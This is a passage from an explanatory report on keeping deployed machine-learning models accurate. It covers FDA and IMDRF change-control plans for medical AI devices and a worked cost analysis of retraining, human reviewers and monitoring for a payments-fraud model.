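| Methods: retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as observed drift or a certain amount of new data |
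| Methods: evaluation | The measures of performance, the statistical tests and the pass marks |
| Methods: release | How it will install updates, inform users and monitor the results |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together |

Much of this is recommendation, since FDA guidance is not binding. The statute, which is binding, exempts a change from a new submission only if the change is consistent with a plan FDA has authorised and the device stays within its intended use. FDA warns that departing from the plan would generally make a device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell across state lines. Changing the plan usually requires another submission.

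One of FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of real emergencies it detects stays within a preset margin of the original's. If a new version passes, the manufacturer can release it. If that version also turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise this without a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

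In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan allows the retraining, but the manufacturer has to determine the right answers by a different standard from the one it had specified, so this case also requires a new submission. The rule makes sense because a manufacturer that could choose the standard after seeing the results could make almost any version pass.

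These plans can cover many mapping errors, because retraining on new data from the intended patients is their standard use. They can also cover some sensing shortages, because FDA allows limited new inputs, such as the patient's age. They generally don't cover new tasks. FDA gives the example of software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. If the manufacturer also trained it to find collapsed lungs, the manufacturer would need a new submission, even if the software did both tasks equally well.

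Regulators in other countries are moving in the same direction. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), also requires changes to stay within the device's original intended use. It calls for quantitative, clinically meaningful pass marks and bars manufacturers from releasing a change that misses them. IMDRF acknowledges that the plans take longer to prepare and review, which could delay a product's launch, and that some countries may not accept them. A manufacturer can reduce the delay by submitting the plan with its first change instead of with the original device.

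A more basic limit is that a plan covers only the changes somebody foresaw. Its tests can also become outdated if they use only old cases, so FDA asks how newer data will supplement or replace the old. FDA has not yet decided how to regulate devices that use generative AI, whose outputs are much harder to list in advance. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on them, seeking views on monitoring after release, among other things (FDA, 2026). MedTech Dive reported that the paper was not new policy and that FDA would take comments until October 19.

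None of this binds the payments company, but it could adopt the same practice. Before each release, it could test the new version on 100 fresh cases of each of the ten types identifiable from the inputs, and reject the version if it mishandled more than three cases of any type. A version that mishandled 10% of all cases of a type would have less than a 1% chance of passing that type's test. Investigating the 1,000 cases would take one reviewer about 17 days, so several reviewers would have to share the work to avoid delaying the release further.

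### The options for the payments company

In the illustrative payments example, an average of 2.25% of cases still fail with monthly retraining and a one-month delay, because new types keep appearing. The frauds that look like type 8 add another 3%, for a total of 5.25%, or 525 cases a day.

Monthly retraining is best if one retrain costs as much as about 2,250 mishandled payments. If it costs as much as 9,000, as assumed earlier, retraining every two months would be best, and every option below would have a failure rate 0.75 points higher. Regol and colleagues warn that the cost of retraining can be hard to determine. It includes collecting and cleaning data, computing, and deploying the model, and a new release also carries risks.

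The company therefore needs a second remedy for the frauds. Ten reviewers would find about 129 of the 300 frauds a day, and 24 would find them all. The company could instead add an input that separates frauds from genuine transfers, such as whether the customer is on the phone during the transfer, and retrain the model to use it.

These figures assume perfect reviewers. If reviewers were right only 90% of the time about both frauds and genuine payments, 24 of them would stop 270 of the 300 frauds but wrongly hold 110 genuine payments, for a total of 140 failures among the lookalikes. Ten reviewers would stop about 116 frauds and wrongly hold 47 genuine payments, for a total of about 231 failures.

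Suppose a missed fraud costs the company $300, a wrongly held payment costs $100 in lost business and complaints, and a reviewer costs $300 a day. The new input costs $600,000 to build and $3,000 a day to run. The last column below adds up the daily costs of missed frauds, wrong holds, reviewers and running the input. It leaves out retraining, the recognisable new types and the cost of building the input.

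| Remedy, besides monthly retraining | Cases failing, perfect reviewers | Cases failing, reviewers right 90% of the time | Daily cost, reviewers right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.25% | 5.25% | $90,000 |
| Ten reviewers | 4.0% | 4.6% | $63,000 |
| 24 reviewers | 2.25% | 3.65% | $27,200 |
| New input that separates the types perfectly | 2.25% | 2.25% | $3,000 |
| Turning away all lookalikes | 13.25% | 13.25% | $110,000 |

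The last row counts each genuine customer turned away as a failure as serious as a wrong hold. If the company counted only the cases it still accepted, the failure rate would be 2.6%, and turning customers away would look better than hiring 24 imperfect reviewers.

Reviewers who were right less than about 79% of the time would increase the number of failures, because genuine payments far outnumber frauds among the lookalikes. They could still save money, because a missed fraud costs three times as much as a wrong hold. With these costs, 24 reviewers are worth paying as long as they are right more than about 59% of the time.

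### The decision

On these figures, the company should retrain monthly, assign 24 reviewers to the lookalikes now, and start building the new input. The reviewers reduce the daily cost by $62,800 while the company builds the input. Once the input works, it saves another $24,200 a day and pays for itself in about 25 days.

Before paying for the full system, the company should try the input on the cases that reviewers are already investigating. In five days, the reviewers would see about 1,500 frauds and 5,500 genuine payments, enough to measure how well the input separates them. But even a perfect input would differ from the reviewers' labels on about a tenth of the cases. A second person should therefore investigate those cases before the company rejects the input or trains a model on the labels.

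This trial matters because a weaker input could be a poor investment. Suppose the input were only as informative as the banks' shared list, which includes the payees in 60% of the frauds and 2% of the genuine lookalikes. Using it alone would cost about $41,200 a day, more than using the 24 reviewers without it. Holding all the matches automatically and having 20 reviewers check the rest would cost about $25,600 a day. That is only about $1,600 a day less than using the 24 reviewers alone, so the input would take about a year to repay its cost.

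If the trial succeeds, the company can retrain the model with the new input and test it on fresh lookalikes while the reviewers are still there. It can then move most of the reviewers to other work. It should keep investigating 100 randomly chosen payments a day so that it can find the next hidden type.

### What would change the decision

The decision assumes the number of frauds stays the same. Twenty-four reviewers can handle 1,440 cases a day, which leaves room for only 40 more. If the number of frauds per day rose by 50 each month, the reviewers would fall behind within a month. Growth would strengthen the case for the new input but require more reviewers in the meantime.

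It also assumes that fraudsters don't adapt. If the input shows whether the customer is on the phone, they may learn to end the call before the transfer. The sensing shortage would then return, even though the input still worked as designed, and the company would need to bring back its reviewers.

The relative costs matter most if the company can't hire enough reviewers. At $300 for a missed fraud and $100 for a wrong hold, it should let the unreviewed lookalikes through. If a missed fraud cost more than about 3.7 times as much as a wrong hold, it should hold them instead. Ten reviewers would then check which payments to release, and most of the payments in the queue would be from genuine customers.

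If the company already had a suitable input in another department's records, it might need few reviewers, or none, after the next release. If privacy law prevented it from collecting the input, it would have to pay reviewers permanently, and a narrower task might be worth reconsidering.

The company should write down in advance which readings will make it reconsider. These would be reasonable while the 24 reviewers are in place:

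| Reading | Expected | Reassess if | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures among 3,000 random cases in a month | About 110 | More than 130 | New types are appearing faster, or the model or reviewers have become worse |
| New types with the same inputs as a type the model handles | None | Investigators confirm one | Another sensing shortage, which retraining won't fix |
| Reviewers' accuracy on 200 cases with known answers | 90% | Below 85% | Fatigue, too much reliance on the model, or a new kind of fraud |
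| Lookalikes a day | 1,400 | More than 1,440 for a week | Growth in frauds or in genuine transfers |
| Time from the newest training data to release | One month | More than six weeks | Slow labelling, testing or approval |
| Cases that need an action outside the 12 procedures | None | The same need keeps recurring | Response shortage |

With 110 failures expected each month, chance alone would push the count above 130 only about once in 40 months. After the new input replaces the reviewers, the expected number falls to about 68, so the company should lower the limit to about 84.

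The random investigations have to be more accurate than the ordinary reviews. Investigators who were wrong 10% of the time would report nearly ten false failures in every 100 cases, compared with fewer than four real ones. Having a second person check each apparent failure would remove most of the false ones, but would add about 13 investigations a day.
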